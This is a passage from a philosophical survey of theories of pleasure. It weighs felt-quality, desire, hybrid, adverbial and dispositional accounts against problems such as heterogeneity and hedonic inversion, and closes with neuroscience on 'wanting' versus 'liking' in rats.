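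Goldstein (1979), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion*, agrees that it can't be an accident that we welcome pleasure and avoid pain, although he thinks pleasure is a special kind of experience. Animals differ enormously in their other tastes, but they all normally welcome pleasant experiences and avoid painful ones, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing deeper explained it. Pain also seems more fitting to dislike than pleasure does.

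Natural selection can explain why animals avoid injuries, because animals that sought them out would have tended to die young. But it doesn't explain why injuries feel bad. If feelings are connected to behaviour only by accident, there could apparently have been animals that felt pleasure while fleeing from fire and pain while eating, and they would have survived just as well.

Alston made a related objection about reasons. He thought it was no accident that enjoying an activity is a reason for doing it. If pleasure were just a quality that we can't analyse, it would be hard to see why it must give anyone a reason, any more than the sound of an oboe must.

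The desire account answers Findlay easily because it defines pleasant experiences as ones that people want. Alston is harder to answer because, as Bain observes, desire theorists haven't explained why frustrated desires are bad.

A felt-quality theorist can reply to Findlay that the link between pleasure and motivation is necessary. According to Sprigge (2000), believing that an experience will be pleasurable tends, by its nature, to make people want it. This seems to conflict with Hume's dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. Striking a match may reliably produce a flame, but the two are separate events, so the striking could have happened without the flame. Expecting a pleasure and being motivated to get it also look like separate states. If they are, it should be possible to expect a pleasure without any tendency to be motivated to get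 it.

Some philosophers reject Hume's dictum here, citing agony as a counterexample. They think people who attend to agony can tell from the feeling itself that it must drive them to escape. This view is appealing, but it may only be that we find it hard to imagine agony without also imagining wanting it to stop.

An ascetic who knows how pleasant a warm bath would be but doesn't take one isn't a clear counterexample to the necessary link. Sprigge claims only a tendency, which a stronger wish to live austerely may outweigh. A counterexample would need an ascetic who wasn't tempted at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that contemporary science suggests the relation between pleasure and motivation is more variable than people once thought, so we should be cautious about calling it necessary.

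### Wanting pleasure because it is good

Goldstein tries to explain why people want pleasure without making the link either accidental or causally necessary. He thinks people want pleasure because it is good and they can recognise that it is. On his account, pleasure gives people a reason to seek it, and intelligent creatures are disposed to do what they have reason to do. A creature that felt pleasure but couldn't respond to reasons might be indifferent to it, so the link isn't strictly necessary. But it is no more an accident than the tendency of sensible people to believe what the evidence supports. Goldstein also defends this explanation against Hume and Epicurus in a later article, *Why people prefer pleasure to pain* (1980).

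Hume argued that we can't keep explaining why we want one thing by citing another. A man exercises to stay healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can't give any reason why he hates pain. Goldstein agrees that the man doesn't hate pain for the sake of something else, but thinks Hume was wrong to assume that every reason for wanting something must be something else one wants. Goldstein thinks the man's reason for hating pain can simply be how it feels.

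This works only if pleasure is good before anyone wants it, and Goldstein uses the Euthyphro question to argue that it is. He imagines a species whose members want, for its own sake, to stand in a corner hitting their heads with a rubber mallet. Wanting this wouldn't make it worthwhile, and he concludes that wanting pleasure can't make pleasure good. The example is convincing about the activity, but if the creatures want the *sensations* for their own sake, a desire theorist can say that they enjoy them, as Heathwood said of the dizzy scientist.

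Someone might also doubt that pleasure is good for a person who doesn't care about it. *The Pleasure Problem and the Spriggean Solution* gives the example of drinking a cool glass of water on a hot day. This seems good for the drinker just because of how it feels, but it is hard to see how that feeling could be good for someone wholly indifferent to it. Goldstein has to reject the intuition that it couldn't be. He can say that the indifferent person is missing something, as someone might fail to see the point of being healthy.

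Animals are a more obvious difficulty, because a puppy licking up milk doesn't seem to be thinking about value. Epicurus took newborn creatures' attraction to pleasure as evidence that this attraction doesn't depend on reason. Goldstein replies that "creatures of elementary intelligence are still capable of elementary insights". For example, a mouse that avoids a turn in a maze after being shocked there can tell left from right, remembers where the shock happened and expects it to happen again.

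But these abilities are all about how to avoid the shock. A mouse that hated shocks without any idea that they were bad would need the same abilities and behave the same way. Goldstein could reply that hating how the shock feels *is* the elementary insight that it is bad, but then it is less clear that the insight explains the hatred.

People who reject pleasure fit Goldstein's view better than you might expect. He points out that Puritans disapproved of pleasure from particular sources, such as card-playing and the theatre. They would still have preferred the tastier of two breakfasts and wanted to enjoy their prayers. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Lise deliberately crushes her finger in a door and calls herself vile. She seems to want pain because she thinks she deserves it, so even she has a reason.

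A harder case is an ascetic who sincerely believes that bodily pleasure is worthless but is still tempted by the bath. If people were attracted to pleasure because they judged it to be good, the temptation should fade along with the judgement. Goldstein might say that the ascetic still recognises the pleasure as good at some less reflective level. This is possible, but it would help to have evidence for the recognition besides the temptation.

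People who come to feel that nothing matters may not provide such evidence. They can lose interest even in simple pleasures and lie in bed all day, as Goldstein should expect if attraction to pleasure depends on seeing value in it. But many of them are probably depressed, and depressed people often enjoy things less, so they may have lost the pleasure first and decided afterwards that nothing was worth doing. They would presumably also still pull their hand off a hot stove.

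### Whether the value of pleasure depends on attitudes

Goldstein's explanation also fails if the value of pleasure comes from people's attitudes. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, discusses an argument that it does, versions of which Kagan and Sobel had suggested earlier. The argument uses the idea of a conative attitude, meaning an attitude such as desire that involves being drawn to something. In outline, it runs:

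1. By its nature, pleasure is something that the person having it has a conative attitude towards.
2. Nothing else in the nature of pleasure gives it value.
3. If both of these are true, any value that pleasure has is subjective.
4. So any value that pleasure has is subjective.

"Subjective" here means that the value depends on somebody's perspective. For example, someone's personality and interests don't make them valuable to us as a friend unless we also trust them and feel close to them. If pleasure is like this, its value isn't intrinsic, because a thing has intrinsic value only if its own nature is enough to make it valuable. A rare stamp isn't intrinsically valuable, because its rarity isn't part of its own nature, as its size and colour are.

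Attitude accounts like Heathwood's support the first two premises, because on these accounts desire alone makes an experience pleasant. Kagan used this to argue against hedonism, reasoning that if pleasures are good because people want them, other things people want should be good too. But Broi thinks this version of the argument won't trouble many people who believe pleasure is intrinsically valuable, because they generally think pleasure is a feeling and so have little reason to accept an attitude account.

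Newer theories that combine feeling and attitude don't help the argument much either. Parfit, for example, thought people have reason to want the whole state of having a sensation and liking it, but it doesn't follow that they always want it.

Broi therefore offers a version meant to work even if pleasure is a feeling. It assumes that pleasure, including how it feels, is nothing over and above a physical state or a functional state, meaning one defined by its causes and effects. It also assumes that this state, by its nature, motivates people to pursue things, including the pleasant experience itself. An itch is similar, since how it feels seems to reflect the urge to scratch. If this is right, a conative attitude towards pleasure is part of what pleasure is, even on felt-quality theories.

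This would also help with Findlay's objection. Broi argues that Hume's dictum doesn't rule out a necessary link between the feeling and the motivation, because they aren't distinct existences. A monk who never acts on his pleasures isn't a counterexample, since he can be motivated by them and still resist.

The new argument's second premise seems weaker. Broi allows that the state underlying pleasure may have features besides its power to motivate. If it does, one of those features might be what makes pleasure good, and the new assumptions don't rule this out. A felt-quality theorist could therefore agree that pleasure always motivates people and still say that it is good because of other aspects of how it feels.

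Broi concludes that people who think pleasure has intrinsic value may have to either give up that claim or deny that feelings are just physical or functional states. Broi suggests that the second option may be the best, although it would seem to place the value of pleasure outside the natural world, which few ethicists would welcome. If the doubt about the second premise is right, people who think pleasure has intrinsic value don't have to choose yet.

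### Explaining desire through pleasure

All this assumes that we understand desire better than pleasure, or at least independently of it. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that we should explain desire in terms of pleasure.

Smithies begins with a case against Heathwood's analysis of being pleased as desire plus belief. Barbara is watching a game in a bar and asks the bartender not to change the channel. She wants to go on watching and knows that she is watching, but she is depressed and feels nothing. Heathwood has a fairly good answer. He counts only what people want for its own sake, and Smithies says that Barbara keeps watching in the hope of starting to enjoy it, which makes it sound as if she wants to watch only as a means to enjoyment. The case would be stronger if she wanted to watch for its own sake and still felt numb.

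In place of Heathwood's account, Smithies proposes roughly this:

> To want something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in what we imagine when we imagine it happening, or displeasure when we imagine it not happening.

The definition mentions imagining because people may lose a desire once they learn whether they will get what they want. In another of his examples, Charlotte wants to see a game only while she is unsure whether she will ever have the chance. Imagining also explains why longing can be bittersweet. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena takes pleasure in imagining that Demetrius loves her, but it pains her that he doesn't.

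Smithies thinks this explains how people know what they want. To find out whether they want another glass of wine, they can imagine having one and notice how they feel. It also explains why Quinn's man who turns on radios has no reason to do so, since the thought of turning them on gives him no pleasure. And it allows for desire without action. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care deeply about the weather but can't do anything. On Smithies's view, they can want sunshine because the thought of it pleases them.

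The definition seems to count some idle fantasies as desires. Someone may enjoy imagining leaving their job and family to live alone in the woods, but deny wanting to. Smithies says they do want to, but only a little, and that their other desires are much stronger. The definition also seems to leave out desires for unpleasant means to an end, such as a long walk in the heat to buy beer. He replies that the walker may be pleased to be making progress towards the beer, or may not want to walk at all and do it only because it is necessary. Both replies are reasonable, but together they give him a lot of freedom to decide what people really want.

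On this view, we can easily say that people want a massage because it will be pleasant. They expect the massage to feel good, so the thought of it pleases them, and wanting it consists in being pleased by that thought. This explanation is circular only if we also explain pleasure by desire. Smithies doesn't, because he takes pleasure to be a feeling that is also a basic favourable attitude.

But Smithies doesn't answer all of Findlay's objection. He adapts David Lewis's example of a madman who feels the same pain as anyone else when he holds his hand over a flame, but whose pain moves him to keep it there. Smithies says that the madman wants the pain to stop but isn't motivated to stop it. If that is possible, people still want what feels good, but it is again contingent that they try to get it.

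*A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) builds on Smithies's approach without assuming any particular view of what desire is. Pallies argues that our attitudes make things good or bad for us when we are disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in those things.

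## Accounts that combine feeling and attitude

Smithies holds that pleasure is both a feeling and a favourable attitude, whereas most philosophers have thought they had to choose between the two. Pallies and Dietz argue that attitude theorists can't leave feeling out. If the attitude that makes experiences pleasant always goes with certain feelings, so that nobody has one without the other, then every pleasure involves feelings of this kind, and attitude theorists face the heterogeneity problem themselves. If the attitude and the feelings can occur separately, two people could feel exactly alike all day while one was enjoying herself and the other was miserable.

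The attitude could be desire, Parfit's liking or Feldman's taking pleasure. Pallies and Dietz call any of these "attraction", because they think the dilemma arises for all of them.

### Amy, Bob and their twins

Amy has a wonderful day at an amusement park with her friends. Twin Amy does all the same things, and the day feels exactly the same to her, down to the rush of the rides and the warm tingle she gets from her friends' jokes. Suppose that being attracted to something is just being disposed to try to continue it, and that people can have or lack this disposition without feeling any different. If Amy has it and Twin Amy doesn't, an attitude theorist must say that Twin Amy gets no pleasure all day. Twin Amy might even be disposed to end everything that Amy is disposed to continue. An attitude theorist who explains unpleasantness by aversion must then say that Twin Amy has a miserable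 day, even though it feels just like Amy's.

Bob has a terrible day. He has itchy, painful haemorrhoids, his employer fires him, and he breaks a toe walking home in freezing rain. Then his girlfriend leaves him, and he cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob's day feels exactly the same, but he has the opposite attitudes, so his day should count as extremely pleasant. The twins feel alike in every respect, not only in their bodily sensations. If Bob walks home thinking that he is a fraud and that his colleagues will be glad he has gone, Twin Bob's walk feels just as it would if he were thinking this too.

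Pallies and Dietz say they don't know what it would mean to call such a day pleasant. They also ask whether Twin Bob is in despair. If he is, then despair can be pleasant, and if he isn't, then something can feel exactly like despair without being despair. They find both answers deeply implausible. The itching is perhaps their weakest example, since one can just about imagine enjoying an itch, but enjoying the whole day is much harder to imagine.

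The twins are examples of hedonic inversion, which Feldman's theory seemed to allow. Haybron used the phrase in 2008, and Kahane uses it in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* in an argument about suffering. Kahane grants attitude theorists that the sensation of pain is neutral in itself and is bad only when the person dislikes it. He uses "suffering" to mean the sensation and the dislike together. But he thinks that suffering couldn't stop being bad without some change in the person's total experience. If that is right, the obvious explanation is that suffering is bad because of how it feels, so the dislike must be something people feel.

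Someone who denies this has to say that a person could be in the same total experiential state as someone in excruciating pain and not mind at all, or even enjoy it intensely. Kahane can't make sense of this. He adds that philosophers who think pain is bad only because people want it to stop never mention this implication. They often mention lobotomy patients, who report feeling pain without being bothered by it. But he points out that nobody has shown that these patients' total experience is the same as that of people who suffer, and if dislike is a feeling, the patients may lack it.

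Parfit suggested to Kahane that strongly disliking a sensation might change how it feels. Suffering would then seem bad because of how it feels, but would really be bad because of the dislike. Kahane replies that if the dislike merely causes this change, the dislike could occur without it, so inversion is still possible. If the two can't occur separately, there is little reason to deny that the feeling matters.

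Kahane also argues that people can be wrong about what they want but not, except perhaps in very unusual circumstances, about whether they are suffering. The argument from inversion doesn't depend on this claim, which is convincing for agony but less so for mild discomfort. In Haybron's example, someone with a whining refrigerator may not realize the noise was unpleasant until it stops.

### Whether inversion is really impossible

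An attitude theorist might say that the twins couldn't feel the same for long. Amy wants to stay at the park, so she will probably wonder which ride has the shortest queue, while someone who wanted to leave would picture herself at home. That may be how people's minds usually work, but it shows only that inversion would be rare. Inversion would be impossible only if the attitude were necessarily linked to some feeling, and a theory that included such a link would no longer leave feeling out. A more sophisticated attitude wouldn't help either, because if people can have it without any particular feeling, someone can construct twins who feel the same but differ in that attitude.

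Another reply is that inversion isn't so strange, because something like it happens whenever tastes differ. Feldman suggests that people who love a certain beer and people who hate it may have roughly the same taste experience. Pallies and Dietz answer that even if the taste is the same, the whole experience probably isn't, since people who hate the beer presumably feel some disgust. Bramble similarly says that when he wishes he could enjoy asparagus, he wants the experience his friends are having, not a new attitude to the experience he already has. Most people who envy someone else's enjoyment probably assume that the other person's experience differs from their own, though the wish doesn't prove that it does.

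A defender of inversion can point out that it only has to be possible, whether or not actual beer drinkers are like this, but then actual beer drinkers are no evidence for it. The defender might instead appeal to Hume's dictum and say that feelings and attitudes, being distinct, can occur in any combination. Pallies and Dietz reply that this assumes pleasure is distinct from feeling, which is what they deny.

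Pallies and Dietz have also heard, often in conversation, that attitude theorists obviously have to accept inversion, because their central claim is that pleasantness isn't a matter of how experiences feel. Pallies and Dietz reply, reasonably, that expecting an implausible consequence doesn't make it more plausible. They claim only that an extreme difference in pleasantness requires *some* difference in feeling, and one can accept this without believing that all pleasures share a warm tingle.

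Attitude theorists would do better to explain why inversion seems impossible. When people imagine Bob's day from the inside, they probably can't help imagining that they hate it, so they never really imagine Twin Bob. This may be true, but if nobody can imagine the feeling without the hatred, one natural explanation is that the hatred is part of the feeling.

Bramble raises a related objection. If an attitude makes experiences pleasant, then every pleasure should include an experience that is neutral in itself and that the attitude is about. With chocolate, this could be the taste, but Bramble can't find anything neutral in euphoria. Even if euphoria includes sensations of lightness and energy that someone might not care about, it is hard to believe that a person could feel exactly as euphoric people do and lack only the attitude.

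Kahane mentions a patient whose case may show the same thing for unpleasantness. After a brain injury, the patient reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between the fingertips and the shoulder, and wanted to avoid it, but couldn't describe it any further. Either the patient felt unpleasantness without a sensation of pain, or the sensation had no definite character. This is only one case, and Kahane admits that such reports need careful interpretation.

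### An attitude that people feel

Suppose, then, that attraction always comes with a feeling of attraction. Twin Amy can't lack the attraction while feeling exactly as Amy does, so inversion is impossible. But every pleasure now involves a feeling of attraction. Pallies and Dietz point out that felt-quality theorists say much the same thing, but call it a feeling of pleasure. Anyone who thinks the pleasures of rollercoasters, food and jokes have no feeling in common should object to both views.

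Attitude theorists could say that there are several different feelings of attraction, perhaps including enthusiasm and yearning. But felt-quality theorists could equally say that satisfaction and excitement are different feelings of pleasure. Attitude theorists could also say that what the different feelings of attraction have in common is that they all produce the same disposition to pursue things. Pallies and Dietz find this idea appealing, but they think felt-quality theorists can use it too. Lin suggests that attraction is easier to find by introspection than pleasure is, but Pallies and Dietz find the two equally elusive.

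A compromise might hold that attraction always involves a certain feeling, but that the feeling can also occur without attraction. This view has both problems, because all pleasures would share the feeling and Twin Amy could have it without being attracted to anything. Another compromise might hold that the feeling guarantees attraction but isn't required for it. Against this view, Pallies and Dietz describe Amy's friend Cara, who has a wonderful day at the park without the feeling, and her miserable twin. An attitude theorist could reply that Cara couldn't have had a wonderful day without the feeling, but the theory would then require the feeling for all great pleasures.

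Pallies and Dietz argue that attitude theorists can't both use the heterogeneity problem as their main objection to the felt-quality account and rule out inversion. They don't claim to have refuted the attitude account, and they doubt that the problem is decisive against anyone. Their argument seems right, and it matters most for writers like Heathwood, who denies that pleasures share a common feeling largely because he can't find one. An attitude theorist who accepts a feeling of attraction keeps some other advantages, such as being able to explain why people aren't indifferent to their pleasures.

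### Putting the two together

In *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies begins with the two simplest hybrid accounts. One is a conjunction, on which an experience is pleasant if it both contains Bramble's distinctive feeling and is one the person wants to be having. (Kagan once sketched a similar account, with a hedonic tone instead of a distinctive feeling.) On this view, nobody can be indifferent to their own pleasure. People can also say that they want an experience because it contains the feeling, which is close to the ordinary idea that they want it because it is pleasant. But we still have to find the feeling in every pleasure. And because the account also requires the desire, unnoticed pleasures are as much of a problem as they were for Heathwood.

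The other is a disjunction, on which an experience is pleasant if it contains the feeling *or* the person wants to be having that experience. Euphoria could then be pleasant because of the feeling, and a cold beer because the drinker wants the taste. This deals with variety rather too easily, because all euphoria and the beer need to have in common is that each has at least one of two quite different things. Pallies thinks both accounts are inelegant because they just join two theories together.

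Lin describes a more unified version, which Pallies calls the composite account and says Lin doesn't finally endorse. It starts with a favourable attitude that consists partly of a certain feeling. A person who is pleased that something is so has an experience made up, at least in part, of this attitude towards it. A sensory pleasure then has two components:

- a sensation, such as the taste of salty peanuts
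- an attitudinal pleasure in the fact that one is now having that sensation

This is close to Feldman's theory with a feeling added, as Mason recommended. It gives Lin a reply to the heterogeneity problem. The taste of peanuts feels nothing like the warmth of the sun, but on this view each is only part of a pleasure, and the complete pleasures feel alike because both include the same felt attitude. Pallies isn't sure what to make of this. He knows what it is like to eat peanuts and to sunbathe, and though both are pleasant, they seem to him to feel nothing alike. Lin's reply explains why people shouldn't compare only the taste and the warmth, but it won't persuade someone who has compared the whole experiences and found nothing in common.

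Lin argues that such hybrids have significant advantages over pure versions of either theory, but the composite account must be revised to rule out inversion. The feeling is only part of the attitude, so it seems Twin Amy could have the feeling without the rest. Lin could add that the feeling never occurs without the attitude. This would rule out inversion, but the account, like Feldman's, would still require babies to take pleasure in the fact that they are having certain sensations.

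Kahane's own account of suffering is also a hybrid, since suffering consists of a neutral sensation and a felt dislike. He thinks this dislike need not feel the same every time and, like Crisp, compares it to being coloured rather than to being red. He also allows that some dislike may have no object, as in anxiety about nothing in particular. The composite account doesn't allow this, because its attitude is always towards some state of affairs.

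### Pleasantness as a way of having a sensation

Pleasantness may be a *way* of having a sensation rather than a feeling added to it. Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, compares having sensations to dancing. A tango and a waltz are different dances, but either can be danced fast. Nobody can attend to the speed while ignoring the dance, yet anyone can see that a fast tango and a fast waltz have speed in common. Similarly, tasting watermelon and touching velvet involve different sensations, but pleasantness is a way of having either one. Philosophers call this kind of account adverbial, because "fast" in "dancing fast" is an adverb.

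Ryle had already denied that enjoying an activity is a second process alongside it. Aydede agrees but, unlike Ryle, takes pleasantness to be part of how experiences feel. This would explain why both sides think introspection supports them. People who look for an extra sensation of pleasure don't find one, but a pleasant taste does feel different from a neutral one.

Aydede leaves it to science to determine what this way of having a sensation consists in. He uses the term "p-desire" for whatever the brain does with incoming sensory information that makes a sensation pleasant. He expects this to include biasing the person towards more of the same stimulus, preparing the muscles for action, assessing how significant the stimulus is, and influencing later choices. Most of this happens without the person's knowledge, but the person consciously experiences it as the pleasantness of the taste.

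According to *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure* (Aydede, 2017), eating watermelon involves one state that registers a certain property of the fruit and another, a p-desire, that favours the presence of that property. The taste is pleasant when the person registers what they p-desire. A p-desire isn't a desire in Heathwood's sense, because it is about the watermelon and not the sensation. An infant can register what it p-desires without thinking about its own sensations.

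The change also avoids an oddity in Heathwood's definition. He requires a desire that this very sensation be occurring now, and Aydede points out that such a desire is satisfied whenever anyone has it. The matching desire about an unpleasant sensation, that it not be occurring, is always frustrated. Aydede wonders what use either desire would be, since the point of desires is to get people to change things whose outcome isn't already settled. Heathwood could reply that favouring a present sensation leads people to prolong it, but the useful desire would then be about the next few moments, and he thinks a desire about the present is what makes the sensation pleasant.

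The comparison with dancing, like Kagan's with loudness, shows that very different things can be alike in a respect that nobody can isolate. But people agree about which dances are fast and can check by counting the beats, whereas they disagree about whether the pleasures of a bath and a beer feel alike. It is therefore still an open question whether pleasantness is like tempo.

Aydede also says that pleasantness can't exist without a sensation, as a limp can't exist without walking. This makes euphoria a problem again, along with cheerful moods that aren't about anything. He can set these aside because his account covers only sensory pleasure, but that leaves their pleasantness unexplained.

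Whether the account rules out inversion depends on how the feeling is related to the brain's processing. Aydede thinks the pleasantness consists in the processing, so Twin Amy couldn't feel the same as Amy while her brain did the opposite. But he mentions that someone who thinks the mental isn't physical could accept his framework and treat the pleasantness and the processing as merely correlated. In that case, the twins seem possible.

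### Experiences that dispose people to want them

Pallies looks for the connection between feeling and attitude somewhere else. When he eats chocolate, he finds that as soon as he is aware of the taste, he wants to be having it, and that he wants this because of how it feels. He builds his weak dispositional account on this observation. In slightly plainer words than his, it is:

> An experience is pleasant for a person if and only if it has a felt quality such that the person is robustly disposed to want experiences with that quality, for their own sake, when they become aware of having one.

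On this account, a felt quality is a complete way of feeling, shared by all experiences that feel exactly alike. This is still an attitude account, but it doesn't require people to want every pleasure they have. Sacks's patient could have been getting pleasure from smells without noticing them, as long as he would have wanted them if he had noticed. The account has more trouble with Bramble's example of being absorbed in a game of tennis. If becoming aware of that experience would change it, it isn't clear what the player is disposed to want.

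Smuts's tragic film is another test, because he wanted the crushing experience while he was having it but denies it was pleasant. Pallies replies that Smuts isn't disposed to want crushing sadness in general, but only when he is watching a film and is ready to appreciate it. But those circumstances surely affect how the experience feels. If Smuts would usually want an experience that felt *just like* watching that film, the weak account seems to imply that watching it was pleasant.

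The weak account also allows inversion, since two people could feel the same and be disposed to want different things. Pallies therefore offers a strong dispositional account, in which the connection is necessary:

> An experience is pleasant if and only if it has at least one felt quality from a certain set. Necessarily, anyone who has an experience with a quality in this set is robustly disposed to want that experience for its own sake when they become aware of having it.

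This is both a felt-quality account and an attitude account. If Amy's day has felt qualities in the set, Twin Amy's day does too, and she must have the same dispositions and the same pleasure.

The view has two versions, which differ over why the connection is necessary. In the functionalist version, having an experience that feels a certain way partly consists in being disposed to want it. The feeling and the disposition aren't distinct, so Hume's dictum doesn't apply. In the necessitation version, they are distinct but can't occur separately, which means rejecting the dictum. Pallies sees Sprigge as a forerunner of this view.

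### Keeping score

Pallies compares all these accounts by how they handle six challenges, abbreviated HONEST. He thinks three of them are problems for felt-quality theorists. Heterogeneity and oppositeness are the familiar worries about whether pleasures feel alike and whether feelings can have opposites. Normativity is the worry that someone might be indifferent to a certain feeling, which would make it hard to see how the feeling could be good for them.

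The other three problems, which are for attitude theorists, are the Euthyphro question, separateness and togetherness. Separateness covers cases where pleasure and the attitude seem to occur without each other, like the film and the unnoticed smells. Togetherness concerns feelings that seem to be necessarily pleasant, such as euphoria, or necessarily unpleasant, such as the feeling of being burned alive.

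A tick means that the account avoids the challenge or, in a few cases, at least makes it less serious.

| Account | Heterogeneity | Oppositeness | Normativity | Euthyphro | Separateness | Togetherness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive feeling | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| Desire | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 3 |
| Conjunction | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 2 |
| Disjunction | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 2 |
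| Composite | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 2 |
| Weak dispositional | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 4 |
| Functionalist | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| Necessitation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |

The functionalist version fails only on the Euthyphro question. If feeling a certain way partly consists in being disposed to want the experience, it seems circular to say that people want it because of how it feels. The necessitation version avoids this because it treats the feeling and the disposition as distinct, so one can explain the other.

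The most obvious objection to this account is that it conflicts with Hume's dictum, which says there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Pallies doubts that the dictum holds for experiences, since it hardly seems an accident that feeling itchy makes people want to scratch, or feeling tired makes them want to lie down. But a functionalist can explain these examples equally well by saying that the urge to scratch is part of feeling itchy. The examples support a necessary connection, but they don't show that it holds between distinct things.

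The necessitation account also conflicts with the intuition, described in *The Pleasure Problem and the Spriggean Solution*, that for any kind of experience, someone could be indifferent to it. Bramble suggests that if he came to believe this was his last moment alive, he might easily stop caring what he was feeling. If he could still feel good at that moment, he could have a pleasure he didn't want. Pallies could say that Bramble would still be disposed to want it, but that the thought of death would keep him from actually wanting it. This is possible, since a robust disposition doesn't always show itself, but it makes the account hard to test.

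Another difficulty is that if the way chocolate feels to Pallies is in the set, nobody can have an experience that feels just like his and be indifferent to it once they notice it. People who find chocolate sickly must then be having a different experience. They may be, but Heathwood's example of the wine taster suggests that people can stop enjoying a flavour while the flavour stays the same. The difference must then lie in some other aspect of how the experience feels, and the obvious suggestion is that it no longer feels good. If every pleasant experience differs from its neutral counterpart in that way, pleasures share a common feeling, and the heterogeneity problem returns. Pallies could say that the difference is a new one in each case, but he would then need a great many necessary connections between unlike feelings and the same disposition, with no explanation for any of them.

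There is also some tension between how the necessitation account avoids the heterogeneity problem and how it avoids the Euthyphro problem. It avoids the first because pleasures needn't feel alike, as long as they all dispose people to want them. It avoids the second because pleasures are pleasant in virtue of their felt qualities and *not* this disposition. But if the disposition doesn't make them pleasant, it is only a reliable sign that they are, and we still don't know why these felt qualities make experiences pleasant and others don't.

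Pallies says that one could dispute individual marks in his table, and some do look disputable. The disjunction gets a tick for separateness because it allows pleasures that people don't want, although it doesn't allow people to want experiences that aren't pleasant. The conjunction does the reverse, so it could explain Smuts's film, but it gets no tick.

He also ranks the challenges by seriousness, with heterogeneity first, followed by togetherness, normativity, the Euthyphro question, separateness and oppositeness. In the totals, however, oppositeness counts as much as heterogeneity. Theorists also get no credit in the table for a good answer to a challenge they face. Moen's example of bread that gradually goes from pleasant to unpleasant is a fairly good answer to the oppositeness challenge, but the distinctive-feeling account still gets no tick there.

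The totals also depend on which challenges are counted. If respecting Hume's dictum were a seventh, the functionalist version would meet it and the necessitation version wouldn't, so each would meet six of the seven. Choosing between them would mean deciding whether it is worse to accept necessary connections between distinct things or to give up saying that people want pleasures because of how those pleasures feel.

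## Evidence from brain and behaviour

On Pallies's highest-scoring account, nobody could have a pleasant experience without being disposed to want it. Philosophers usually test such claims by imagining people like Twin Amy. Experimenters can alter an animal's brain and see whether its efforts to get food and its enjoyment of the food change together. In rats, one often changes without the other, though those efforts may not show the kind of wanting that philosophers have in mind.

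### Wanting and liking in rats

In the 1980s most psychologists and neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to send signals, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The neuroscientist Roy Wise thought that the brain translated dopamine signals into experiences of euphoria and "yumminess". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Kent Berridge recalls sharing this view. He and his colleagues also assumed that wanting something and liking it necessarily went together, until their experiments on rats changed their minds.

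Researchers needed to measure how much a rat likes a food separately from how hard it tries to get the food. They couldn't use the amount it eats, because a rat has to approach food to eat it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains the taste reactivity test, in which the experimenter delivers a solution straight into the rat's mouth and watches its face. When the solution is sweet, the rat relaxes its face and licks its lips, much as a human baby does.

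According to *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, these reactions stay the same when researchers block dopamine with drugs, and even when they destroy many of the neurons that release it. But *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, and that lowering dopamine has the opposite effect. Berridge therefore distinguishes "wanting", which depends on dopamine, from "liking", which the facial reactions measure. The quotation marks are useful because the experiments record effort and lip-licking, from which researchers can only infer what the rat feels.

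"Liking" seems to depend more on opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine. *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (Kragel, Treadway and colleagues, 2023) describes how injecting opioid drugs into "hotspots" in rats' brains strengthens the rats' facial reactions. These hotspots take up about a tenth of the structures that contain them. Injecting the same drugs into neighbouring "coldspots" weakens the reactions.

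Another way of measuring liking gives a different result. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get shorter when the drink is less sweet. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that raclopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, shortens the bursts just as diluting the sugar does, which looks like reduced liking. Defenders of Berridge's distinction answer that a rat has to keep choosing to lick, so a loss of motivation could shorten the bursts too. That is a fair answer, but it would apply to any measure that involves voluntary behaviour, so the claim that dopamine doesn't affect liking depends rather heavily on one test.

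The human evidence is thinner. Kragel and colleagues analysed a study of about 20 people who took either naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo. Naloxone reduced the pleasure they reported from erotic images, but it didn't clearly reduce their pleasure from winning money. Similar studies have had inconsistent results, and some suggest that blocking opioids affects motivation more than pleasure. Opioids do seem to be involved in pleasures other than food and sex. In *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, listeners averaged about six chills each while a scanner tracked these receptors.

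### Whether the rats refute the desire account

On the simplest desire account, pleasure is getting what one wants, and the more one wants something, the more pleasant it is to get it. Rats with raised dopamine seem to be a counterexample, since they work harder for sugar but don't appear to enjoy it more. Rats with very little dopamine seem to be another, because they do little to get sugar but still lick their lips when some arrives. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, draws on neuroscience in rejecting Heathwood's theory.

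Heathwood's account differs from the simplest one. The experiments measure a rat's efforts to get food it doesn't yet have, whereas on his definition a taste is pleasant only if the rat, while tasting it, wants to be having that very taste. He already accepts that one desire can occur without the other, because he wanted his Froot Loops until he tasted them. He can say that dopamine affects the first kind of desire and that a rat licking its lips has the second.

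I think this would be a successful defence if it didn't make "desire" such a strange word for the attitude.

The attitude that makes sugar pleasant would depend on different brain mechanisms from the wanting that makes rats run down runways and presumably motivates people too. Parfit's later view, on which liking a sensation isn't a desire, fits the results more naturally. So does the felt-quality account, on which the rat licks its lips because the sugar tastes good to it. The experiments separate liking from pursuit, but they don't show whether liking is a feeling or an attitude.

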